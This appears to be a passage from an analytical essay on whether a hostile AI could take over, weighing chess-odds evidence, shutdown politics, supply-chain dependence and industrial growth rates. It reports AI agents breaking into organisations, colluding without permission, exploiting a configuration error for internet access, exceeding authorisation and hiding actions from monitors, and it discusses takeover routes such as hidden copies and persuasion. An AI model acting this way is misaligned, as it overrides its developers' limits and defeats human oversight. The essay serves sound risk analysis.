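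AI agents have now broken into real organisations. Hundreds of agents cooperated without anyone telling them to, and their developer took a week to recognise them. Critics can therefore no longer say that such break-ins are beyond AI, or that copies would be unable to work together. These agents were well short of superintelligence, so defenders of the takeover scenarios have good reason to expect much more from a superintelligence.

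But an agent that breaks into a company hasn't necessarily gained control of it. To become independent, it would have to run on computers that its developer couldn't switch off, pay for them or hide the theft, and stay there after the owners started looking for it. The agents were also being tested on hacking, using computers and tools that people had given them. The incidents are strong evidence that an AI could get into other people's systems, but weaker evidence that it could keep what it found there.

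### Why people exploit so little

If money, helpers and computers are so easy to get, clever people should take over companies and countries much more often than they do. Mowshowitz thinks such takeovers are rare mostly because the people who attempt them have limits, such as too little time and trust.

One of his readers described these limits in more detail. Someone who wants power has one body and 24 hours in a day, many of which go on sleeping, eating and paying bills. Success brings the temptation to stop and enjoy the money. It also creates enemies, who may interfere secretly, so that plans fail for reasons the plotter never discovers. Anyone who wants to go further needs help, but ambitious allies may betray him and hired workers may take his money and do a bad job. An AI would escape some of these problems more easily than others:

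| What holds people back | Whether it would hold back an AI |
|---|---|
| One body and limited time | Hardly, if it had enough computers to run copies |
| The temptation to stop and enjoy success | Probably not, if it kept pursuing one distant goal |
| Treacherous partners | Less among its own copies, but just as much among human allies |
| Careless employees | Yes, although it could supervise each of them more closely |
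| Fear of punishment | Less, since nobody can imprison it, but people could seize its money and chips |
| Enemies who interfere | Yes, and probably more once people knew what it was |

The reader concluded that an AI would have a much easier time than a human plotter. That seems likely, but the explanation is weak because some human organisations have already overcome many of the same limits. Intelligence agencies employ thousands of skilled people, work around the clock, keep secrets for decades and have far more money than any individual criminal. They sometimes help overthrow governments, but they often fail and rarely gain lasting control even when they succeed, which a lack of time or talent does not explain well.

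Defenders could say that these agencies face rivals, and that their employees get tired, disagree and defect. An AI with loyal copies and no rival might do much better. The absence of other superintelligences is therefore as important here as in Mowshowitz's ten-step plan.

Criminals' use of AI agents may provide some evidence before any AI tries to take power for itself. If our main protection is a shortage of skilled and patient plotters, cheap agents should lead to many more successful frauds and break-ins. If the agents become much more capable and these crimes increase only a little, banks, companies and governments are probably harder to exploit than Mowshowitz thinks.

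## Whether people and rival AIs could stop it

An AI that had money, helpers and computers could still lose. Its opponents would start with the armies, the power stations and nearly all the chips, and they might have powerful AIs of their own. Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz expect the AI to win anyway. Nobody has seen a war between people and a smarter machine, so both sides of the debate often compare it to chess, where machines have beaten people for decades.

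### Chess with missing pieces

Defenders say you can predict that Stockfish will win without predicting its moves. If Anyone Builds It explains why this is true even though everybody knows the rules of chess. The rules determine what follows from every move, but no player can work out all the consequences, and the stronger player has worked out more of them. When Stockfish makes a move that looks pointless, you learn that you had missed something about the position.

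Lee's complaints that chess has simple rules and no hidden information apply here too, but his best objection, made in Understanding AI, is that chess players start with equal resources, so even a small difference in skill can decide the game. A hostile AI and its opponents would not start out equal. One of his readers adds that chess players can usually tell who is ahead and always know when the game is over, neither of which is true in biology.

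Chess players can test the point about resources by giving odds, a long-standing practice of removing some of the stronger player's pieces to even up a mismatch. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal describes playing odds games against the chess engine Stockfish. titotal is an amateur with a rating of about 1100, half that of a chess master, and had an estimated chance of about one in 1.3 million of winning an even game. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won about 90 percent of the time. When it started without two bishops, Stockfish won about half the games. When it started without a rook, titotal needed around 50 attempts to beat it once.

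titotal won mainly by swapping pieces. By the usual count each side starts with 39 points of material, of which the queen is worth nine, so titotal led by 39 to 30. If each side then lost all its bishops and knights, the score would be 27 to 18, and the human's advantage would have grown from 30 to 50 percent. Stockfish would also have fewer pieces left to set traps with. titotal concludes that the usual argument proves too much. If a much cleverer player could always find a way to win, Stockfish would win without its queen, and it doesn't.

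Stockfish isn't designed for this kind of game, though. It looks for the best move against a strong opponent, whereas a player who is far behind needs to set problems that a weaker opponent will get wrong. Developers have since trained versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, to play with missing pieces. Participants in the discussion of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* say that Leela was trained against programs that imitate human play. It also avoids the even swaps that titotal relied on.

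Leela's results are much better than Stockfish's. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) reports its matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers both fast games against top grandmasters and a slow event where strong players competed for prize money. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for titled players who came out ahead over 30 games in which Leela started without its queen and they started without a knight.

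| Human side | Leela's handicap | Time for the human | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura | A knight | A few minutes a game | Won 14–2 |
| Nakamura | A rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | A rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Strong players with an average rating of 2166 | A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
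| Jeffery Xiong, a leading grandmaster | A queen for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Lost 14–20 |

Xiong was the only person to win the prize. In the first 300 or so games of that challenge, played at slightly faster speeds, Leela had scored over 86 percent. In Jerusalem, everyone who beat it played with at least 97 percent accuracy, the chess site's measure of how good each move was. Nakamura drew a very fast match in which Leela played without a queen.

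These results help the defenders, because they show that people who know chess well had badly underestimated how far skill could make up for missing pieces. According to Leela Chess Zero, nobody on the project imagined two years before the Jerusalem event that Leela would be crushing grandmasters while playing without a rook. If experts can misjudge this in a game they have studied all their lives, a critic shouldn't be too sure that a particular lead in money and weapons would keep us safe. Some lead would still be large enough, just as Leela, even with its special training, loses to strong players if you take away enough of its pieces.

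Time also made a large difference. Leela played quickly in all these games, so longer games gave extra thinking time only to the humans. Leela Chess Zero estimates that moving from three minutes to 90 improved human play at rook odds by about 600 rating points. The expected score of a player who is *d* points stronger is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

which comes to about 97 percent when *d* is 600. In January 2025 the grandmaster Joel Benjamin played Leela with an extra knight and an hour a game, plus 30 seconds a move. He was ahead by 4–3 with one game left, although Nakamura, a much stronger player, had managed only two points out of 16 at the same handicap in fast games. People would probably do best against an AI in a slow conflict, and an AI that thought much faster than they did would try to keep the conflict fast.

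Leela also had practice that a hostile AI couldn't get from real wars. Its handicapped versions had played more than a million games by December 2025, and their developers kept adjusting them.

One contributor to the discussion of Leela's results had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess, but eventually beat Leela when it played without bishops and knights. He thought he could do this because Leela had so few possible moves that he could check each one for danger. This suggests that limiting what an AI can reach might protect people better than adding to their own forces. titotal accepts that in a real conflict, unlike in chess, secrets, new technology and betrayal would favour the cleverer side. But the difference in resources could also be far greater than a queen, especially if armies acted together against an AI that still needed people to supply its electricity. titotal adds that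 an AI would struggle to stop a missile heading for its server farm by intelligence alone.

titotal's argument applies best if people discover the AI early. Commenters replied that a superintelligence wouldn't reveal that there was a fight until it had already made sure of winning. Chess can't tell us whether it could manage that, because both players know when the game has begun.

### Asking the second-best AI for help

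A person can easily avoid losing badly to a chess program by running another copy of it and playing the moves it recommends. Lee thinks people could do the same against a hostile AI. He expects the first superhuman system to be only slightly cleverer than the cleverest people, and rival laboratories to catch up within a few months. Developers can also give copies of the same model different instructions or further training, so one copy might help defend us against another. In Understanding AI, he therefore asks whether the best AI will be dramatically smarter than "humans advised by the second-best AI".

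Whether people and rival AIs could stop a takeover depends on how far ahead the best AI is, and a lead of a few months is larger the faster AI improves. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its closest rival. If the amount of useful research its AI can do doubles every year, its AI can do about 19 percent more than the rival's. If the amount doubles every month, it can do eight times as much. Lee's argument is therefore much stronger if AI keeps improving at a steady pace than if AIs begin to speed up their own development.

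So far the lead has been small, at least among systems that companies have released. The firm Artificial Analysis compares AI models using an index that combines several benchmarks. *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as tied for first place with 53 points in early September. By the end of the month, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. The Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its best open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). People could use such a model to defend themselves without an AI company's permission, but criminals or another AI could use it too.

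These scores don't measure how useful a model would be in a conflict. They also leave out unreleased models, so a company may be further ahead than outsiders know, and its rivals can't ask its unreleased model for advice. *Could a company overpower nations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a firm with sole access to a vast workforce of superintelligent AIs might develop weapons that threatened even the American military. One remedy would be to keep several companies level, but the post points out that this conflicts with preventing an AI takeover, because companies with close rivals have to race and can't slow down to check what they have built, as a company well ahead could.

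Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs enlisted to help us against other AIs would be on our side. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare the idea to a few children governing a city of sociopaths by keeping them divided into factions. The children can pay informers from a chest of treasure, but only until the sociopaths realise they could take the chest. They also argue that an AI chosen to watch other AIs has to be clever enough to understand their tricks, yet not so clever that we need to worry about it betraying us. They add that separately trained AIs can already send one another hidden messages.

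According to Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), Yudkowsky expects advanced AIs to avoid fighting by making agreements. Ideally, they would read each other's code and adopt a shared set of aims that gave each as much of the future as it could expect to win by force. Bayesian Investor doubts that this would work so neatly, partly because an AI's aims may not fit into a formula.

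Collusion would also be risky for the weaker AIs. Once the strongest one had defeated humanity, it might have no more reason to share with them than with us. Still, rivals sometimes agree at somebody else's expense, as European empires did when they divided most of Africa among themselves in the nineteenth century. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also cooperated without permission, but they all came from one company, so their case is weaker evidence of what rival companies' AIs would do.

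Mowshowitz reports a different objection from Max Harms of MIRI in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Harms argues that several equally powerful AIs would make the situation more dangerous, because each developer would have less time to invest in safety and less room for mistakes.

A simple example shows when this is right. Suppose there are five powerful AIs and each has an independent 10 percent chance of being hostile. The chance that at least one is hostile is about 41 percent, compared with 10 percent with only one AI, but the chance that all five are hostile is only one in 100,000. Having more AIs would be worse if a single hostile one could do fatal damage before anyone responded, and much safer if a single friendly one could stop the rest. If every company trained its AIs in similar ways, they might all turn out hostile for the same reason, so the extra ones would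 add much less protection than this example suggests.

Competition might also force a hostile AI to act before it was ready, because somebody might build a rival while it waited. That could lead to failed early attempts that give people the warning they need, but it could also mean that a takeover attempt came sooner.

A gradual approach to superintelligence would leave more time for all this. A commenter on MIRI's essay *The Problem* argued that three years of working with nearly human-level AIs would make it far more complicated to judge whether a takeover was likely. People could use those years to test AI helpers, work out which ones to trust and improve computer security, but they could also put AIs in charge of more and more.

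### Whether anyone would switch it off

Mowshowitz's plan relies on people failing to shut the AI down after they notice it. He expects some people to call for a shutdown and others, not all of them working for the AI, to say there is nothing to worry about. Many companies would be making money from the AI, and the AI would use all its skill at persuasion to influence the debate.

Even if most of the world did agree, he doubts that people could carry out the decision. Nobody would want to shut down the whole internet, and the AI would have no central computer to unplug. People would have to find every machine running a copy while the AI set up new ones. Suppose they found 80 percent of the hidden copies each month. If each surviving copy set up four more, the total would stay the same. Finding that many would be difficult, but the AI could still lose, because every new copy needs chips and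 electricity. If the survivors could set up only two more each, the total would fall by 40 percent a month.

MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, an essay in a series that presents individual authors' views, argues that an AI may not need to hide copies. People will give it control of important systems because it does the work better. The essay imagines two investment firms with equally good AIs. One employs a team that must understand every trade before the firm makes it, and the other does what its AI recommends. If the AIs are better than human traders, the second firm can make thousands more trades a day and earn much more. As the same thing happens elsewhere, people who insist on understanding their AI's advice will lose business to people who don't.

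Firms in real markets also lose money when they trust software too much. In 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes because of a faulty program. Such losses give firms a reason to pay for checks, even ones that slow them down. But these checks mainly protect firms from an AI that makes mistakes. A hostile AI that wanted firms to give it more control would have good reason to trade well until it had enough.

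The essay then explains why people would find it hard to take back control. If a hospital uses AI to save 200 patients a week instead of 100, removing the AI would mean 100 more deaths every week. Past power cuts suggest the harm a wider shutdown might do. The 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States lasted 29 hours and caused as many as 90 deaths, and about 700 people died when the Texas grid failed in 2021. The essay calls the belief that we can just turn everything off a "fabricated option", because a shutdown may never win enough support to happen, even if it is physically possible.

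MIRI's historical example is rather weak. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the American government considered cutting off the nation's electricity for two minutes in his honour. Critics objected that this would be dangerous and expensive, and President Hoover asked people to dim their lights for one minute instead. Nobody had anything to lose by skipping the tribute, and MIRI acknowledges that honouring an inventor is a poorer reason to cut the power than defending humanity.

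According to Mowshowitz, Gary Marcus assumes in his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book that humanity would unite and act ruthlessly once it knew that the AI was against it. There is some precedent for this. On 11 September 2001, American authorities grounded all civilian flights within a few hours, at enormous cost. But everyone could see that attack, and one agency had the power to order the planes down. People dying in the Sable story's pandemic wouldn't know that they were under attack, and might be relying on the attacker for treatment.

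Both sides could be right about different situations. If an AI runs only on its developer's chips, one company can turn it off without anyone else's consent. After it has copied itself onto stolen computers, many companies and governments have to cooperate to shut it down. Once hospitals and power grids depend on it, a shutdown may harm people even if it succeeds. Marcus's confidence seems most reasonable in the first situation, but people would then have the least evidence that a shutdown was necessary.

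### Pauses and politics in 2026

AI companies did halt some training and testing in 2026. After OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, it paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). After break-ins by its own models, Anthropic halted external tests of their hacking skills and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

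In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. Later that month, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

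These decisions count against the idea that nobody would stop at the first sign of trouble. The companies gave up time, and in one case a major product release, without waiting for a disaster. But each company chose to act, and only had to deal with its own systems. OpenAI didn't have to persuade a rival or a foreign government, and its models weren't trying to keep running on computers it couldn't control.

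The September pause was also short. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted on 1 October, eleven days after the incident, having tightened security and cut off internet access. It announced the restart on 23 October. Google announced its new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, while OpenAI was still paused. A company that stops alone can expect its competitors to carry on, which is much like the pressure *Takeover Not Required* describes.

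OpenAI used the pause to try something like Lee's proposal. It told teams of AI agents to break out of the environments meant to contain them, and they found flaws nobody at the company had known about. They also discovered that a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, would let attackers run their own code on other people's computers. This is good evidence that AIs can help people strengthen their defences before a conflict, but weaker evidence that they would be reliable during one, because these agents had no apparent reason to hide what they found.

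METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, also reported on 22 October that an earlier review had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards on its working systems, but the two groups hadn't checked the repairs. People need to see what an AI is doing to decide in time whether to shut it down.

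Political leaders did less than the companies. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for AI companies to admit outside evaluators, for the industry to coordinate and for countries to cooperate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that companies needed to control the pace and promised, like Anthropic, to admit evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

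On 29 September Donald Trump and representatives of six technology companies signed a White House accord. They agreed on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Trump said the same day that he would never "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). A few days earlier he had said that the United States would not slow down.

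Marcus was writing about an open attack on humanity, and the incidents of 2026 were break-ins at companies, so this is not a fair test of his prediction. It does suggest that governments may respond slowly to warnings before such an attack, when a shutdown would be easiest. The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could be more useful than the accord in an emergency, since an American company can pause its own training but can't switch off a copy running in a Chinese data centre.

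## Factories, energy and supply chains

An AI that nobody could switch off would still stop working if its electricity failed. People keep the grid running, repair the pumps that cool the data centres, and make chips to replace the ones that burn out. If the AI killed them before it had another way to get this work done, it would soon stop running.

Ending human control, killing everyone and running an economy without people are separate achievements. An AI has ended human control once nobody who objects can stop it. It may not need robots for that, because power-station staff usually keep working under a new government, even one they hate. To kill everyone, it needs a weapon that reaches people everywhere. To run an economy without people, it needs machines that can make and repair everything it depends on, including the machines themselves.

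### The logistics objection

One critic of fast takeover scenarios thinks it would be harder for an AI to automate enough of the economy to no longer need people than to kill them. If everyone died tomorrow, power grids would start to collapse within days, most generators would stop within weeks or months, and nobody would be making spare parts. The critic guesses that an AI in this position would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before it could keep producing robots, since it would have very little computing power and people have already used up the easiest ores and fuels. No calculation supports those numbers, but the objection hardly depends on them, because the AI couldn't keep running without electricity.

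If this is right, a sensible AI has to keep people alive and working for years. Nanotechnology that could make everything from local materials would free it from supply chains, but the critic expects developing it to take at least a year of real experiments. Until then, the AI's best chance might be to stay inside the company that built it and secretly misuse the company's chips, since it might not be able to run anywhere else. Companies would then have a good chance of catching it by monitoring their own systems. An AI facing a long and risky project might also accept a deal that it would refuse if it could win in a week.

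But people can bargain with an AI only if they know there is something to bargain about. Engineers who think of it as a useful colleague won't threaten to cut its power.

### Starting again from scrap

Steven Byrnes, who is much closer to Yudkowsky's view than most AI safety researchers are, answers the objection in *Foom & Doom 1*. He describes its usual form as the claim that wiping out humans would be "a murder-suicide", which an AI with long-term goals would avoid. He believes AIs could kill everyone after very little preparation and work their way back to running the world alone. He finds this more plausible if the world already has enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs, as he expects.

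In the simplest version of this idea, everyone dies at once, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip powered by a solar panel and controls two crude robots. The robots collect chips and panels from empty houses to run more copies of the AI, and they build more robots out of scrap. If every robot could build another in a month, two would become a million in 19 months, as long as the scrap lasted.

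Solar panels can work for 30 years, and an AI could look after its chips far better than most owners do. If 5 percent of the chips failed each year, about a fifth would still work after 30 years. In that time the AI would have to learn to make new ones. It might draw the circuits with electron beams, which needs much simpler equipment than today's chip factories but is very slow. No company could make money at that speed, but an AI with no competitors could fill huge warehouses with the machines. It would still have to produce very pure silicon and chemicals using salvaged equipment, and nobody has tried anything like that.

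The critic conceded that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild industry, though slowly and painfully. The remaining dispute is largely over how much hardware such an AI needs. A rooftop panel might average 70 watts over day and night, so a GPU that draws 700 watts needs ten panels and some batteries. If one GPU can run a human-level AI, the panels would fit on the roof of a house. Sable's hidden copy, with its 2,000 GPUs, would need 20,000 panels, and the 200,000 GPUs it used on its first night would need two million, not counting cooling.

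Byrnes guesses that a human-level AI will need about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card provides, even for training. He bases this largely on his views about what the brain computes. He is describing a kind of AI that nobody has invented, and he doesn't expect today's language models ever to become superintelligent. The critic's argument about the first few weeks is much harder to answer if the AI needs a large data centre.

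### Taking control before automating

*Foom & Doom 1* also mentions a slower scenario in which the AI first manoeuvres itself into power. People then spend a few decades building more and more chips and robots, and humans go extinct only after that. Byrnes doesn't think the AI would need to wait that long, but this scenario answers the logistics objection even if he is wrong about scrap.

Suppose the critic is right about nearly everything to do with factories, so that automation is slow and people do the work throughout. If the AI gains control in the second year and finishes automating in the thirtieth, people have two years to stop it and spend the other 28 building their own replacements. The AI's long dependence on people is reassuring only if they could use it to win back control.

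The German occupation of the Netherlands shows how an AI might take over while it still depends on human workers. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the country of nine million surrendered within a day. The occupiers then relied on Dutch workers for years, until around 30,000 railway workers went on strike in September 1944. The Germans brought in their own crews to run military trains and blocked food shipments to the cities, and roughly 20,000 people died in the famine that followed. Allied armies ended the occupation the next spring.

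An AI without robots couldn't bring in its own crews, so a strike would be much more dangerous to it. It would also start without an invading army, and the army was a major reason the Dutch surrendered. But the Dutch knew they were occupied and had allies coming. People whose AI had gained power by making them richer might see no reason to strike, and if every government depended on the same AI, nobody would come to help.

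### What extinction would require

In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published a study of whether an AI could kill every human being, leaving aside whether it would want to. Its first author, Michael Vermeer, describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They looked at nuclear weapons, disease and climate change.

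They concluded that causing human extinction would be very hard but not impossible. People are so numerous and widely scattered that even a war using every nuclear weapon would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of us would still leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought that engineered diseases could kill nearly everyone, but that an AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. An AI might also make the planet uninhabitable with industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, if it could hide their production from international monitoring.

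According to Scientific American, an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to carry on without human support

The last item is the logistics objection again. Society would collapse well before the last survivors died, so the AI would have to kill the remaining people without a working economy to support it. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

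The study's standard is much harder to meet than takeover, since an AI could leave 800,000 people alive and still control the future. An AI already in charge could also displace people gradually by using the land and energy they needed, which the study doesn't cover because it analyzes three existing threats. The study supports the critics most where it treats a quick massacre as a poor plan for an AI that still needs people.

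### Industry that copies itself

How long an AI would keep needing people depends on how fast robots and factories could make more robots and factories. If their number doubles every *T* months, it grows about a thousandfold in 10*T* months, since ten doublings multiply it by 2^10, or 1,024.

Suppose an AI starts with a thousandth of the industry it needs. If the doubling time *T* is 12 months, it needs ten years, during which governments can change several times and people can build other AIs. If *T* is one month, it needs ten months, less time than Moderna took to get its Covid-19 vaccine authorised. In both cases the growth looks harmless for a long time, because the AI has only about 3 percent of what it needs at the halfway point and adds half of the total in the last doubling.

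Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has tried to estimate *T*. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) assumes an AI that can do all human cognitive work at a competitive cost, and argues that it could also operate robots. Binder uses the American government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, together with figures for the equipment each industry holds. Von Neumann had shown how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes.

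A toy economy shows how the calculation works. Suppose that making $1 worth of machines a year takes $1 worth of existing machinery and 20 cents' worth of electricity, and that supplying $1 worth of electricity a year takes $3 worth of machinery. Each dollar of yearly machine output then requires $1.60 worth of machinery. If nothing wears out and the economy continuously reinvests all its output, its machinery grows at a rate of 1/1.6, or 62.5 percent a year, and doubles in about 13 months. If power stations cost twice as much, each dollar of output requires $2.20 worth of machinery, and the whole economy takes about 18 months to double.

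With the real tables, Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its output in about a year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included. Making robots and computer chips ten times as expensive hardly changes the result, because they are a small part of total output. Today's economy grows much more slowly mainly because we consume about four-fifths of what we produce, since there is no point in building factories that nobody can staff. An automated economy that gave half its output to people would double every 20 months. Doubling would take closer to two years if the economy stopped burning fossil fuels, although a hostile AI might not care about the climate.

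These estimates involve no new technology and no superintelligence, and better production methods could make growth faster. In an interview with Forethought, Binder argues that raw materials would not be a firm limit and that competition would make it hard for countries to hold back. But the calculation describes an economy at peace. Factories are large and stay where they are, so an opponent could find and bomb them much more easily than a hidden copy of a program.

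In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for a much shorter doubling time of one week, and the limits that natural resources might impose. They divide the change into three phases: AIs direct human workers, then machines copy themselves without human help, and finally factories build things with atomic precision. The first phase fits Byrnes's slower story, since an AI could already be running much of the economy while people did the physical work.

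In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson gives a historical reason to take such speeds seriously. By his account, human activity doubled about every quarter of a million years among foragers, every thousand years under farming and every fifteen years under industry. Growth therefore sped up about 250 times with farming and 67 times with industry. Another speedup of that size would cut the doubling time to roughly three weeks to three months. Two earlier changes are very little to extrapolate from, and we can't infer from them what machinery could grow that fast.

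| Doubling time | Time for a thousandfold increase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 150 years | Hanson's figure for the industrial era |
| 20 months | 17 years | Binder, with half of output reinvested |
| 12 months | 10 years | Binder, with everything reinvested |
| 1 month | 10 months | Within the range implied by Hanson's earlier changes |
| 1 week | 10 weeks | A case discussed by Forethought |
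| 1 hour | 10 hours | The molecular factories in the Sable story |

### Starting from today's factories

Binder's yearly doubling applies to an economy that is already automated. Binder expects that if AI that could do human work arrived now, total output would take several years to double, because the world has few suitable robots or the machine tools needed to make them. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

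Chip factories may be harder to build quickly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's most advanced chips, began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and started large-scale production there in late 2024. Over that time, industry would grow about elevenfold if the economy doubled every year, and more than four trillionfold if it doubled every month. The second figure is absurd, so monthly doubling is possible only if new plants take a few months at most. Companies have built chip plants in Taiwan in about half the time that American ones take, so some of the delay comes from permits and inexperience, but nobody has come close to building one in a few months.

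The industry is also concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and three companies make most of the world's working memory. An AI that gained influence over a few firms could direct much of the supply to itself, but people could also cut off that supply by closing a few plants if they realised in time that they needed to.

Electricity looks like less of a problem for an AI that already has control. All data centres together used only about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, so the AI could run many more chips by taking power from other users. But it would need people to keep the power stations working, and they would notice the power cuts.

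The world's factories installed a little over half a million industrial robots in 2024, most of them arms that repeat a fixed set of movements. Binder calculates that a more general robot costing $30,000 would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of a person who earned $30 an hour. Unitree, a Chinese company, already sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, but it can't yet replace such a worker.

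Savings like these would give people their own reason to build the robots. RAND warns in a separate paper on robotics that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". An AI that could take them over would skip the slow early doublings, although the robots would still need spare parts and somewhere to charge.

Even a very large robot workforce might leave the AI dependent on people. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. A few jobs that robots couldn't do would therefore hardly slow growth. But if one of those jobs were repairing the machines that make chips, the AI would need the repairers as much after that growth as before, so it would still have reason not to kill them.
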